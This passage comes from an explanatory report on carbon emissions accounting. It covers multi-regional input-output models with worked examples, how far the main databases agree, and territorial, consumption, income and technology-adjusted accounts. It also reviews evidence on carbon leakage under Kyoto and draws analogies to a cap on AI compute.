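When a rule attributes emissions by contract, buyers can comply just by rearranging their contracts, a practice called shuffling. Bushnell and colleagues compare this to a consumer boycott, which fails if enough other customers are happy to buy from the boycotted firm. Shuffling is easiest when plenty of supply already satisfies the rule and buyers not covered by it don't care how their electricity is generated.

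Compute has no clean and dirty versions, so the swap between the dam and the coal plant has no exact equivalent. But a cap that counts compute against the renter's state would still depend on who signs the lease. If only some states had joined, a company close to its state's allowance could ask a partner in a state outside the cap to rent the cluster and pass on the results. The chips would do the same work, but the compute would no longer count toward the cap. Tracing ownership up to the parent company would catch a subsidiary, such as ByteDance's Spring in Singapore, but probably not an independent partner.

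In the simulation, the cap on the whole western grid worked because there were no outside buyers for the coal power. A compute cap covering every state with potential renters would have the same advantage, because a new lease could move a cluster from one state's allowance to another's but could not remove it from the total.

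## How are emissions traced to the consumers of traded goods, and how far do the models agree?

California's rules trace electricity only one step, from the importer back to a power plant. A car's supply chain is much longer. Its steel and wiring may come from different countries, the steelworks bought ore and power from somewhere else, and no contract connects the driver to the mine. Economists therefore use averages to calculate the carbon dioxide behind each purchase, rather than tracing individual goods. They take these averages from a multi-regional input-output model (MRIO model), a set of tables showing what each industry in each country sells to every other.

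The Stockholm Environment Institute brief *Consumption-based accounting reveals global redistribution of carbon emissions* (2017) lists what a modeller needs to know to trace emissions to consumers: what a country's consumers buy, which supply chains lead from those purchases back to the places of production, and how much production in each place pollutes. Many statistics offices compile input-output tables, which cover the first two for their own economy. To follow supply chains across borders, the builders of multi-regional input-output (MRIO) models link these national tables using trade statistics.

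### An example with two countries

The economist Wassily Leontief worked out the mathematics for a single economy in the 1930s, and it applies almost unchanged to many countries. Suppose the world has two countries with one industry each. The table shows a year's sales, in units of value.

| Seller | To industry 1 | To industry 2 | To consumers in country 1 | To consumers in country 2 | Total output |
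|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry 1 | 13.2 | 28.8 | 80 | 10 | 132 |
| Industry 2 | 26.4 | 57.6 | 20 | 40 | 144 |

The first two columns show inputs, which the buying industry uses up in production. The next two show final demand, the goods that reach consumers.

Dividing each industry's purchases by its output gives the input matrix, A. Industry 1 buys 13.2 units from itself and 26.4 from industry 2 to produce 132, so per unit of output it needs 0.1 units from itself and 0.2 from industry 2. Industry 2 needs 0.2 units from industry 1 and 0.4 from itself per unit of output. The rows of A are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4).

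Total output, x, has to cover both the inputs that industries use and final demand, y:

x = Ax + y

Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)^-1 y

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The inverse here has the rows (1.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.8). Its first column means that for consumers to receive one unit from industry 1, industry 1 must produce 1.2 units in total and industry 2 must produce 0.4, once all the suppliers' suppliers are included. Final demand is 90 units for industry 1 and 60 for industry 2. Multiplying gives outputs of 1.2 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 132 and 0.4 × 90 + 1.8 × 60 = 144, as in the table.

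If industry 1 emits 0.5 tonnes per unit of output and industry 2 emits 2 tonnes, the emissions vector is f = (0.5, 2). Territorial emissions are then 0.5 × 132 = 66 tonnes in country 1 and 2 × 144 = 288 tonnes in country 2.

Multiplying f by the inverse attributes emissions to consumers. The result, f(I − A)^-1, is (1.4, 3.8), so supplying consumers with one unit from industry 1 emits 1.4 tonnes in total, and one unit from industry 2 emits 3.8. The inverse adds up the emissions from an infinite series of supplier rounds. For each unit from industry 1, the industry itself emits 0.5 tonnes, its direct suppliers emit 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.45, their suppliers emit 0.225, the next round emits 0.1125, and so on, for a total of 1.4.

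Consumers in country 1 buy 80 units from industry 1 and 20 from industry 2, so their consumption emissions are 80 × 1.4 + 20 × 3.8 = 188 tonnes. Country 2's consumption emissions are 10 × 1.4 + 40 × 3.8 = 166 tonnes. The same method also shows where those tonnes were emitted.

| Tonnes emitted for | In country 1 | In country 2 | Consumption total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers in country 1 | 52 | 136 | 188 |
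| Consumers in country 2 | 14 | 152 | 166 |
| Territorial total | 66 | 288 | 354 |

The row sums give the consumption accounts, and the column sums give the territorial ones. Both sets of accounts total 354 because each tonne appears in exactly one cell. Country 1's consumption account also equals its territorial emissions minus the emissions in its exports plus those in its imports, or 66 − 14 + 136 = 188.

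Of the 136 tonnes, industry 2 emits only 40 in making the 20 units that consumers in country 1 import directly. Another 64 tonnes are linked to goods that these consumers buy from their own country's industry, which uses inputs from abroad. Counting only finished imports would miss those 64 tonnes.

### The databases and why they differ

The Global Carbon Budget, the yearly assessment that supplies the most widely used consumption figures, relies on the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP) database. According to *Beyond Production-Based Accounting* (2025), a comparison of ways to attribute emissions, the version in use covers 141 countries and 57 sectors. That makes about 8,000 country-industry pairs and an input matrix with some 65 million entries. Compilers have to estimate most of the sales figures behind these entries because nobody surveys that many.

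Other databases of this kind include Eora and GLORIA, from the University of Sydney, and EXIOBASE, from a European research consortium. The OECD also produces tables, which it bases on its members' official statistics. The World Input-Output Database (WIOD) was important in early comparisons, but its last main release only covers years up to 2014.

| Database | Countries and regions | Industries or products |
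|---|---|---|
| GTAP (version above) | 141 | 57 |
| Eora | About 190 | From 26 to about 500, depending on the country |
| EXIOBASE 3 | 44 countries, 5 wider regions | 163 industries, 200 products |
| OECD (2023 edition) | 76 countries, rest of world | 45 |
| GLORIA | 164 | 120 |
| WIOD (2016 release) | 43 countries, rest of world | 56 |

The models' results differ partly because of their emissions data. According to *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026), estimates of global fossil emissions differ most often because they include different sources. Some datasets cover only the burning of fuel, while others add cement-making and gas flaring. Modellers can also introduce errors when they match emissions to monetary data. Input-output tables follow the residence principle, so a modeller who paired them with Denmark's territorial emissions would leave out what Danish ships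 emit abroad.

Sector detail affects the results because a model assigns every product of an industry the same emissions per unit of value. Suppose steel causes 4 tonnes of emissions per unit of value, tools cause 1 tonne, and the two have equal sales. A database that combines them uses the average of 2.5 tonnes, so it assigns 25 tonnes to a country that imports 10 units of tools. A database that separates them assigns 10. The tables also record money rather than weight, so a buyer who pays double for the same steel appears to have caused double the emissions.

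The trade tables then have to balance, which means that each sale has one value and each industry's output equals its total sales. The exporter and importer of a shipment often report different values for it, because one includes freight and insurance or because the goods passed through a third country's port. Compilers adjust the entries until everything adds up, and they have to decide whose figures to trust more, so two teams can start from the same statistics and end up with different tables.

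### How closely the results agree

Territorial datasets agree closely enough to set a fairly high standard for consumption-based models. Friedlingstein and colleagues compare the main series that aim to cover all sources of fossil carbon dioxide. The cumulative totals in these series for 1750 to 2022 range from 480 to 492 billion tonnes of carbon, a spread of 2.5%. Part of this agreement comes from inputs the series share, and national totals can differ by more.

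Moran and Wood (2014), in *Convergence Between the Eora, WIOD, EXIOBASE, and OpenEU's Consumption-Based Carbon Accounts*, compared consumption accounts from four models, of which OpenEU is based on GTAP. When all four used the same emissions data, the results for most major economies differed by less than 10%. This is reassuring about the trade tables, but using the same emissions data removed a main cause of disagreement between the models.

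*A Structural Decomposition Approach to Comparing MRIO Databases* (Owen, Steen-Olsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2014) examines why results from Eora, GTAP and WIOD differ. A consumption account is the product of the emissions vector, the Leontief inverse and final demand. Swapping these components between databases one at a time shows how much of the gap each explains. The emissions data and the inverse both contributed substantially, so better emissions inventories alone would not make the models agree.

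In *Uncertainty of Consumption-Based Carbon Accounts*, Rodrigues, Moran, Wood and colleagues (2018) used five databases to estimate how far the inputs might be wrong, then generated many random versions of the world economy within those margins. The uncertainty of national carbon accounts ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on the country. Data on electricity generation, especially Chinese data, contributed most to this uncertainty. They also found that errors in the inputs tend to be correlated, so earlier work that treated them as independent let too many cancel out and understated the total uncertainty.

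More recently, *Beyond Production-Based Accounting* puts the uncertainty of the Global Carbon Budget's consumption totals at roughly 5–10%, and calls this comparable to the uncertainty of territorial inventories. It adds that flows between individual pairs of countries may be less certain. The comparison with inventories seems a little generous. A consumption account starts from the inventories of every trading partner, so it includes their errors as well as those in the trade tables, though some of these errors will offset each other.

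In the two-country example, an error in one country's data can distort the other's consumption account. If country 2 reports 1.8 tonnes per unit when the true figure is 2, country 1's consumption account falls by about 7%, from 188 tonnes to about 174, even though country 1 has measured everything correctly. Its territorial account remains 66 tonnes.

### The latest figures

The newest edition of the Global Carbon Budget appeared in November 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that territorial fossil CO2 emissions will fall in 2026 by 0.9% in China, 1.3% in the United States and 1.5% in the EU, and rise by 4.4% in India. The 2025 tonnages below come from Friedlingstein and colleagues.

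Consumption figures are published later than territorial ones. A policy brief from T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks advising the G20, uses Global Carbon Budget data to give the net emissions embodied in trade for 2021, which are the emissions from producing a country's exports minus those from producing its imports. The last column applies those 2021 percentages to the 2025 tonnages, so it is a rough estimate that assumes trade patterns have not changed.

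| | Territorial emissions, 2025 (billion tonnes) | Net trade in emissions, 2021 (share of territorial) | Rough consumption emissions, 2025 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12.3 | Exports 9% | 11.2 |
| United States | 5.0 | Imports 11% | 5.6 |
| India | 3.2 | Exports 8% | 2.9 |
| EU | 2.4 | Imports 25% | 3.0 |

CEIC's *China Environmental*, a data vendor's copy of an earlier edition of the series, lists China's consumption-based emissions as 10.4 billion tonnes for 2021 and 10.3 billion for 2022.

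China is the largest emitter under both territorial and consumption-based accounting, far ahead of the United States. The choice of method matters more lower in the ranking, where India emits a third more than the EU by territory but about the same amount by consumption. China's territorial emissions per person were 60% above the EU's in 2024, and applying the same trade percentages would reduce that gap to about 16%.

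Some countries have much larger gaps than these four. In 2021 the United Kingdom's net imports of emissions equalled 48% of its territorial total, and South Africa's net exports equalled 30% of its own. The G20's advanced economies together imported a net 1.55 billion tonnes, while its emerging economies exported a net 2.02 billion. The difference, almost half a billion tonnes, must have gone to consumers outside the G20.

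The EU's consumption footprint usually exceeds its production emissions by around a fifth, according to Eurostat figures cited by the environmental policy institute IEEP (2026). The Global Carbon Budget figure in the table is a quarter, but it covers only carbon dioxide, while Eurostat's covers all greenhouse gases, so the two need not conflict. The EU is a clear net importer of emissions on both estimates.

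The other three are less certain, because an uncertainty of 5–10% is about as large as their gaps. But the two accounts share their emissions data, so an error there shifts both. In the example with the misreported 1.8 tonnes, country 1's excess of consumption over territorial emissions drops from 122 tonnes to 108, which still clearly makes it a net importer of emissions. Errors in the trade tables matter more, because they affect only the consumption account. India's 8% could therefore be well off, although the models would have to be quite wrong to reverse its sign.

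### Where the models fall short

The biggest weakness of consumption-based figures for anyone setting a yearly limit is that they rely on old data and arrive late. *Beyond Production-Based Accounting* says the detailed calculations behind the Global Carbon Budget's series to 2021 exist for only six years, the last of them 2014. Researchers fill in the other years from GDP and trade data. The 2021 figures therefore reflect how much countries traded that year, but they use 2014 data on which industries supply which. Our World in Data's *Per capita consumption-based CO₂ emissions* (2026) notes that the consumption series also runs a year behind the territorial one because detailed trade data take longer to arrive. The consumption series cannot go back before 1990.

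Coverage is also weaker for small and poor countries. Our World in Data says that countries without good enough trade data have no consumption account. They produce only about 3% of global emissions, but a treaty that admitted them would need a number for each. EXIOBASE and WIOD merge most small countries into larger regions. Where a poor country does have an account, it depends heavily on other countries' statistics. In SEI's own model, only 46% of the emissions behind low-income countries' consumption in 2007 occurred in low-income countries. Size does not fully explain the problem, since Rodrigues and colleagues found that uncertainty does not fall much as emissions grow.

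The consumption series also excludes emissions from international ships and aircraft, about 1.2 billion tonnes in 2025, from every country's total. Switching to consumption-based accounting therefore does not by itself assign these emissions to a country.

MRIO models provide little information about single products. The OECD's 45 industries include just one for computers, electronics and optical equipment, so an Nvidia GPU and a cheap printer from the same country are assigned the same emissions per dollar. This would be a serious problem if the method were applied to AI compute, with f measured in operations per dollar of output instead of tonnes. Rented chips fall under IT and information services, along with payroll software and website hosting. The model would divide a cluster's operations among all of that industry's customers in proportion to their spending, so a firm that had rented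 10,000 GPUs would be assigned as many operations as one that had spent the same amount on bookkeeping software. A cloud provider's billing records would be far more useful, at least for identifying the renter.

Annual compliance also needs figures that don't change after publication. Friedlingstein and colleagues warn that any figure in their dataset may change in a later edition, including those for years long past. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest edition raised past fossil emissions by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because new research suggests that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought. The increase is about twice the fall in global emissions projected for 2026. Researchers should make such corrections, but a government that met its limit under last year's edition might find that it exceeded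 the limit under this year's.

A country's consumption emissions can also change substantially without any action by its government. If industry 2 in the example halves its emissions to 1 tonne per unit, country 1's consumption emissions fall from 188 tonnes to 120, though its consumers buy exactly what they bought before. The number is therefore not much use for testing whether country 1's government kept a promise. Whether the country deserves credit for the fall is a separate question about responsibility.

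T20 Brasil argues that data are no longer a barrier to consumption accounting, at least among the G20, and wants its members to publish regular figures using one agreed method. The data do seem good enough for that. An agreed method would remove many of the differences between databases, although it would not make the chosen one correct. But even this brief asks only for non-binding consumption targets, alongside countries' existing territorial targets. A binding compute cap would need more accurate data, because an error of 5–10% matters a great deal under a fixed limit.

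## Who should be held responsible: producer, consumer, fuel supplier or all of them?

An input-output model can trace an emission forward to the consumers of the finished goods or, just as well, back to the people who supplied the fuel or earned money along the way. The choice between these accounts depends on what one thinks makes a country responsible, so better data won't settle it.

A short supply chain makes the options easier to compare. An oil company in country F sells $20 of fuel to a factory in country M. The factory adds $30 of value and sells its goods for $50 to a shop in country S. The shop adds another $50 of value and sells the goods to local consumers for $100. The oil company emits 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide by burning some of its own oil, and the factory emits 90 tonnes by burning the rest.

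| Tonnes counted against | F (fuel) | M (manufacturing) | S (services) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Consumption-based | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Extraction-based | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Income-based | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| Shared, by value added | 10 | 54 | 36 |

Extraction-based accounting counts emissions against the state that extracted the fuel, so F gets all 100 tonnes. Income-based accounting, which Marques, Rodrigues and colleagues (2012), in *Income-based environmental responsibility*, apply to 112 countries and regions, follows emissions to the people who earned wages, profits, rents or taxes by supplying the polluter. A country's total is

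income-based emissions = territorial emissions − home emissions that imported inputs made possible + foreign emissions that exports made possible.

The oil company earned $20 of the $50 that the factory's goods sold for, so F takes 40% of the factory's 90 tonnes (36 tonnes) in addition to its own 10, and M keeps the other 54.

### Who caused it, who benefited and who can reduce it?

People who argue about these rules often conflate who caused the emission, who benefited from it, and who can best reduce it. Asking who caused it does little to narrow down who is responsible. The factory burned the oil, but it needed a supplier and customers to do so, and each can blame the others.

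The best argument for territorial accounting is that M's government can regulate the factory and S's can't. *Consumption-based carbon accounting* (Afionis, Sakai and colleagues, 2016) reviews the debate and reports Liu's argument that consumption accounting targets the same producers indirectly, through their customers. On this argument, governments might as well regulate the producers and let them pass on the cost. But M controls how its factory makes the goods, not how many of them S wants. One study in the review found that British consumption caused as many emissions abroad as at home, and a target limited to British territory doesn't cover the emissions abroad.

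The argument for consumption accounting is that consumers in S benefit from the goods, and M would not have made them if nobody had been willing to pay. Consumption is also very unequal. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) finds that countries with very high human development had 20% of the world's people in 2022 but 48% of its consumption-based carbon dioxide emissions. Most of that inequality appears in territorial accounts too, since the group's consumption-based and territorial totals differed by only 3.7% of global emissions.

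Producers benefit as well as consumers. M gets jobs and profits, and its companies chose to make the goods and may have advertised them. S would also be responsible for a factory it does not control, and would presumably want to check M's measurements. Afionis and colleagues recall that after the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, developing countries cited their sovereignty in refusing international checks on policies for which they had received no outside support. Importing less would not necessarily reduce emissions either. The review describes work by Jakob and others in which an EU policy against the emissions in Chinese goods shifts Chinese production from exports to domestic industries that pollute more.

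The argument for extraction-based accounting rests more on convenience than blame. Davis, Peters and Caldeira (2011), in *The supply chain of CO2 emissions*, point out that fossil fuels are concentrated in a few places and that relatively few parties extract and refine them. Regulation at the well, mine or refinery might therefore cost less to run and leave fewer opportunities for leakage. It would also reach a great deal of trade, since fuels that crossed a border produced 37% of global emissions, compared with 23% from making traded goods. In a compute account, the chip supplier would take the fuel supplier's place.

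But F cannot make M's factory more efficient, and if F alone sold less oil, other exporters could replace much of it. An extraction account also needs a separate rule for emissions that involve no fossil fuel, such as methane from cattle.

Income-based accounting applies the benefit argument to sellers. Marques and colleagues compare its use in policy to an income tax that would tax a shareholder in a coal plant more heavily than an investor in farming. They suggest that Norway could lower its emissions total under this method by selling fuel only to countries with efficient production. However, inefficient buyers could get their fuel from other sellers, much as electricity buyers can switch suppliers under California's rules, which makes the suggestion less promising.

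### Dividing emissions along the chain

Companies often want to report the emissions of their whole supply chain, but if they and consumers all do this, they count the same tonne several times. In *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007) propose that each supplier take responsibility for part of the emissions attributed to it and pass the rest to its customer. Gallego and Lenzen had worked out the mathematics in 2005 but not said how large each part should be.

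An equal split is the obvious choice, but it is easy to manipulate. Splitting 50–50 at every sale would leave the consumers in S with about 24 tonnes. If a trading company that only resold the goods then joined the chain between the shop and the consumers, their part would halve to about 12. Lenzen and colleagues avoid this by tying the split to value added:

share a supplier keeps = value added ÷ net output

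Net output is the value of what an industry sells, excluding sales within the industry itself. A reseller that adds no value is assigned no emissions, and its presence doesn't change the emissions assigned to anyone else.

| | Emissions received | Own emissions | Share kept | Tonnes kept | Tonnes passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil company, F | 0 | 10 | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Factory, M | 0 | 90 | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% | 54 | 36 |
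| Shop, S | 36 | 0 | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 18 | 18 |
| Consumers, S | 18 | 0 | All | 18 | 0 |

The reasoning is that a company that adds more value usually transforms its inputs more, so it has more control over the product. That is only roughly true. If the shop doubled its mark-up to $100, it would be responsible for 24 tonnes and its customers for 12, even though the goods and their emissions would not change.

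Lenzen and colleagues tried the idea out on a range of organisations and met objections. Some pointed out that destructive industries that add very little value would keep little responsibility. The researchers accepted this because their formula is meant to assign responsibility by influence rather than damage. Others wanted to use only the operating surplus, the part of value added that a company is free to spend on cutting pollution. The researchers objected that the results would then depend on how statisticians group companies into industries. Their own formula is also somewhat sensitive to grouping. If the oil company and the factory merged, the new firm would buy in nothing and keep all 100 tonnes, whereas the separate firms kept 64.

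Parties that share responsibility may also each give it little attention. Lenzen and colleagues quote a study of waste policy that found that sharing responsibility among producers, users and local governments weakened the push to prevent waste.

This kind of sharing assigns none of the factory's emissions to the fuel supplier, because emissions move only towards the consumer. M keeps 54 tonnes under both the income-based and the shared account. The other 36 go back to F in the income-based account and forward to S in the shared one. A rival indicator by Rodrigues and others includes both supplier and consumer by averaging a country's consumption-based and income-based totals, which gives F 23 tonnes, M 27 and S 50. Lenzen and colleagues see no good reason to weight the two equally, since buyers and sellers often differ in what they know and how much choice they have. Rodrigues and Domingos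 compare the two approaches in *Consumer and producer environmental responsibility* and conclude that they have different implications.

### Norway, China and the United Kingdom

Marques and colleagues calculated three of these accounts for 2004. The last column averages their consumption-based and income-based figures.

| Million tonnes of CO2, 2004 | Territorial | Consumption-based | Income-based | Average of the last two |
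|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (fuel exporter) | 52 | 47 | 143 | 95 |
| China (manufacturing exporter) | 4,071 | 3,147 | 3,451 | 3,299 |
| United Kingdom (service economy) | 438 | 657 | 542 | 600 |

Norway's emissions look low under both production-based and consumption-based accounting, partly because of its hydropower. But its income-based total is almost three times its territorial total, and its income-based emissions per person, at 31 tonnes, were the highest in the world. An extraction-based total would almost certainly be even higher, because it would include all the emissions from burning Norway's oil and gas rather than only some of them.

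China's total falls by 23% under consumption accounting, and in 2009 its government argued that it should not be held responsible for emissions from producing its exports. The United Kingdom's total is lowest under territorial accounting and 50% higher under consumption accounting. These figures are old, and the gap between China's two totals has since narrowed, but they show why governments are unlikely to agree on a principle by discussing fairness alone.

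### Credit for clean exports

A weakness of consumption-based accounting is that when a country cleans up a factory that sells abroad, the whole reduction in emissions goes to its customers' accounts. The country could also use its dirtiest technology for exports without affecting its own total.

Kander, Jiborn and colleagues (2015), in *National greenhouse-gas accounting for effective climate policy on international trade*, set three conditions for a better account. It should respond to things a country can influence. A country should not be able to lower its total in ways that raise global emissions. And national totals should add up to the world total. They argue that territorial and consumption-based accounting both fail to meet the first two, and propose a technology-adjusted account:

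technology-adjusted emissions = territorial emissions + emissions in imports − exports valued at world-market average emissions per unit.

Suppose a country emits 40 tonnes making goods for its own people, imports goods whose production emitted 15 tonnes abroad, and exports 10 units of steel. Steel on the world market averages 2 tonnes of emissions per unit. The table shows what happens if the country's steelworks cut their emissions from 3 tonnes per unit to 1.

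| | Steel at 3 tonnes per unit | Steel at 1 tonne per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial | 70 | 50 |
| Consumption-based | 55 | 55 |
| Technology-adjusted | 65 | 45 |

Kander and colleagues reason that if a country had not exported its steel, another producer would probably have made it with about average emissions. A clean exporter therefore gets credit for displacing dirtier production, and a dirty one gets a penalty. For this reason, *Technology-adjusted carbon accounting* (Baumert, Jiborn and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as a measure of shared responsibility.

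The credit is slightly too small, because the world average includes the country's own steel. If the country supplies a tenth of all traded steel, the average drops to 1.8 tonnes and its account falls by 18 tonnes instead of 20. The other steel exporters can now subtract only 1.8 tonnes for each of their 90 units, so their accounts rise by a total of 18 tonnes, even though their plants run as before. That rise may be reasonable in a measure of performance, but it would be hard to defend in a binding limit.

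Kander and colleagues applied the adjustment to 40 countries. The EU's total was above its territorial emissions under plain consumption accounting but below them after the adjustment, so some of Europe's apparent outsourcing of pollution was a difference in how cleanly Europe and its trading partners produce. The US total remained above its territorial emissions, and China's was between its territorial and consumption-based figures.

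These results depend on fairly coarse data, with only 35 sectors per country, so a country that exports only medicines could get undeserved credit because its exports are compared with the average for all chemicals. In *Technology-Adjusted National Carbon Accounting for Greener Trade Pattern*, Zhang also finds that the original method does not adequately measure the emissions that exports cause between particular countries and sectors, and proposes a more general version.

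### What makes an emission a country's own?

Net zero pledges have made this question urgent, because a country that promises to remove as much carbon as it emits has to know which emissions are its own. In *Which emissions are mine?*, the philosopher Christian Barry argues that every method proposed so far is inadequate. He disagrees with those who think consumption accounting would be a clear moral improvement on territorial accounting.

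The supply chain from F to S gives some support to that view. If an emission belongs to whoever caused it, controlled it or gained from it, the factory's 90 tonnes belong to some extent to all three countries. Ordinary blame can overlap in this way. For example, two people who push a car into a river together can each be fully to blame. National accounts can't simply record moral responsibility, because the countries' shares have to add up to the total.

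One option is to stop looking for a single account. Some of the organisations that Lenzen and colleagues consulted held that producer and consumer totals are two views of the same number and should not be mixed. That works for public information, but a country with a binding limit needs one figure. Lenzen and colleagues concede that any division of emissions between producers and consumers involves a value judgment. A government could accept this, and even Barry's conclusion, and still assign the duty to whoever can best carry it out. For a cap, the question of who can best do so seems the most useful of the three to start from.

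### Fossil fuel production and the law

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued a non-binding advisory opinion on what international law requires of states on climate change. The Court said that a state may commit an internationally wrongful act if it fails to take appropriate action to protect the climate. Its examples include failures involving fossil fuel production and consumption, exploration licences and subsidies.

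However, the wrongful act is the breach of a duty, not the emission itself. For private companies, the test is whether the state took due care to regulate them. IISD's *ICJ Advisory Opinion Fossil Fuel Feuds in the Hague* notes that the Court did not declare all fossil fuel activity illegal. It interprets the opinion as also requiring states to consider the emissions from burning the fuel when they assess the environmental impact of a new extraction project.

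The Court therefore did not need to choose an accounting rule. It held that the law can deal with several states being responsible for the same damage. F could be at fault for a reckless drilling licence and M for leaving its factory unregulated, even over the same barrel of oil. Under a cap, though, counting that barrel in full against both countries would be double counting.

### Do any countries have consumption-based targets?

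No national government appears to have adopted a binding limit on its consumption emissions. In 2016 Afionis and colleagues observed that international talks on targets dealt only with emissions at the point of production. The Hot or Cool Institute, a sustainable consumption think tank, considers the Nordic countries leaders in recognising household demand as a cause of emissions. In 2022 a cross-party parliamentary committee in Sweden made a non-binding proposal for a consumption-based target.

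Peters (2008), in *From Production-Based to Consumption-Based National Emissions Inventories*, warned that greater uncertainty and a wider boundary might make consumption-based accounts hard to use directly in climate policy. He discussed weighting them together with production-based inventories, and less direct uses. So far, governments have mostly used consumption-based accounts as extra information alongside their territorial targets.

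## Does counting by territory drive emissions abroad?

A country with a territorial target can move towards it by closing a cement works and importing the cement. If a foreign works burns more coal to fill the new orders, part of the emissions cut at home is added to another country's account. When climate policy at home raises emissions abroad, economists call the increase "carbon leakage". The Kyoto Protocol made the risk obvious, because its binding limits did not apply to China or India.

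Counting emissions by territory doesn't by itself drive them abroad. Leakage occurs only if some territories limit emissions more strictly than others, and economists have reached quite different conclusions about how much to expect.

### What counts as leakage

The leakage rate, which Lo Prete and colleagues estimated for California, is the part of a domestic cut that higher emissions elsewhere cancel out:

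leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad caused by the policy ÷ cut in emissions at home

Suppose country A introduces a carbon price and its emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 80. Most of the cut comes from better insulation and cleaner power, but one cement plant also closes. A's builders now buy cement from an older plant in country B, which emits an extra 6 tonnes to supply them. The leakage rate is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%, and world emissions fall by 14 tonnes instead of 20.

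It is hard to tell which emissions the policy caused. Over the same years, A's consumers may also buy more phones and clothes from B because wages are lower there. Afionis and colleagues distinguish "strong" leakage, which climate policy causes, from "weak" leakage, which covers all the emissions abroad behind a country's consumption, whatever the reason. If the phones and clothes add 30 tonnes to B's emissions, that increase would have happened without the carbon price, and abolishing the carbon price would not reverse it. Someone would therefore be wrong to divide B's whole increase of 36 tonnes by A's cut of 20, get a leakage rate of 180%, and conclude that the carbon price did more harm than good.

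### Emissions in trade since 1990

A great deal of production did move abroad. *Growth in Emission Transfers Via International Trade from 1990 to 2008* (Peters, Minx and colleagues, 2011) estimates that net transfers from developing to developed countries grew from 0.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 to 1.6 billion in 2008. The increase was larger than the cuts countries made under Kyoto. Afionis and colleagues cite average growth of 17% a year, which matches these totals if each year's increase is a percentage of the 1990 level. Compound growth was about 8% a year.

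Peters and colleagues also found that most of the growth in these figures came from manufacturing that uses relatively little energy. A carbon price adds little to the cost of making a shirt or a toy, so it poorly explains why the factory moved. The timing doesn't fit well either, because the EU's carbon market opened only in 2005 and Kyoto's limits applied from 2008, when the period that Peters and colleagues studied was ending. The figures therefore don't prove that Kyoto pushed more emissions abroad than it saved, although journalists and campaigners can easily read them that way.

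The flow seems to have stopped growing since then. According to T20 Brasil, the G20's advanced economies had net imports of 1.55 billion tonnes in 2021, about the same as the 2008 figure for all developed countries, though the two groups differ. The flow has still grown for some countries. SDG Action's *Beyond domestic emissions* reports that Greece's domestic emissions fell after 2016 while the emissions abroad from Greek consumption rose. Leakage could explain this, but so could Greeks buying more imported goods as their economy recovered.

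### How a policy can push emissions abroad

Emissions move abroad most directly when production shifts between existing plants. A carbon price raises a European steelworks' costs, and a competitor in a country without a carbon price undercuts it and takes its orders. The amount of emissions that moves depends partly on whether the suppliers change too. A car factory that relocates takes few emissions with it if it keeps buying European steel, but many more if it switches to local steel.

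Investment responds more slowly. A company may keep its old European plants running and build the next one elsewhere, so the effect on emissions could take a decade or more to appear and would also be harder to reverse.

The last channel works through fuel markets, and it can operate even if no factory moves and no company loses an order to a foreign competitor. If countries with climate policies burn less oil, the world price falls and drivers and industries elsewhere burn more. Suppose the first group avoids 20 million tonnes of emissions and the lower price adds 5 million in other countries. The leakage rate is then 25%. A tariff on imported goods does little to reduce this leakage.

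### What the models forecast

Most early estimates came from computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how prices and production across the world economy adjust to a policy. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) summarises the results for the Kyoto Protocol. Most models gave leakage rates between 5% and 40%. One by Elliott and others gave 15–25%, depending on the tax rate, and one by Babiker gave rates as high as 130%.

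The spread comes mostly from different assumptions. Babiker's highest figure comes from a version in which heavy industry has economies of scale and buyers treat one country's products as identical to another's, so a small cost difference can move a whole industry. If customers care where their steel comes from, or transport is expensive, much less production moves. Forecasts of 5%, 20% and 40% are all plausible on this evidence.

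### What happened under Kyoto

Aichele and Felbermayr wanted to replace the forecasts with a measurement. They built a database of the carbon dioxide emitted in producing the goods that 40 countries traded with each other in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007, including emissions by the exporters' suppliers. For part of the analysis, they preferred a simpler calculation that counted only emissions inside the exporting country, because a full MRIO model would also reflect what happened in third countries.

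They then compared trade between the same pairs of countries before and after one of them took on a Kyoto commitment. They included a separate term for each country in each year to remove the effect of anything that changed all of a country's trade at once, such as a recession. Commitments raised a country's carbon imports from countries without commitments by about 8%, and made those imports about 3% more carbon-intensive. The effect was robust in at least five of the 12 industries, including basic metals, paper, and a group that contains cement. They found no sign of it in textiles or wood products.

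The 8% is the rise in emissions from imports, not a leakage rate, which would compare that rise with the emissions cut at home. If a country's imports from uncommitted countries would otherwise have accounted for 50 tonnes of emissions, an 8% rise adds 4 tonnes. Leakage is then 20% if the country cut 20 tonnes at home and 100% if it cut 4.

Felbermayr (2018) found a more pessimistic result using the years 1995–2000 and 2004–2007: Kyoto had reduced countries' territorial emissions but had not affected their carbon footprints, meaning their consumption-based totals. Because countries that chose to ratify Kyoto might have cut emissions anyway, he used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would ratify, reasoning that joining the court reflects a willingness to join treaties but does not itself affect emissions.

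An unchanged footprint is not enough to show that imports cancelled the whole cut. Noisy estimates can hide a fall in footprints, and the data stop in 2007, before Kyoto's limits applied. Chinese exports also grew very fast after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, which makes Kyoto's effect hard to isolate in either analysis.

### What happened under the EU ETS

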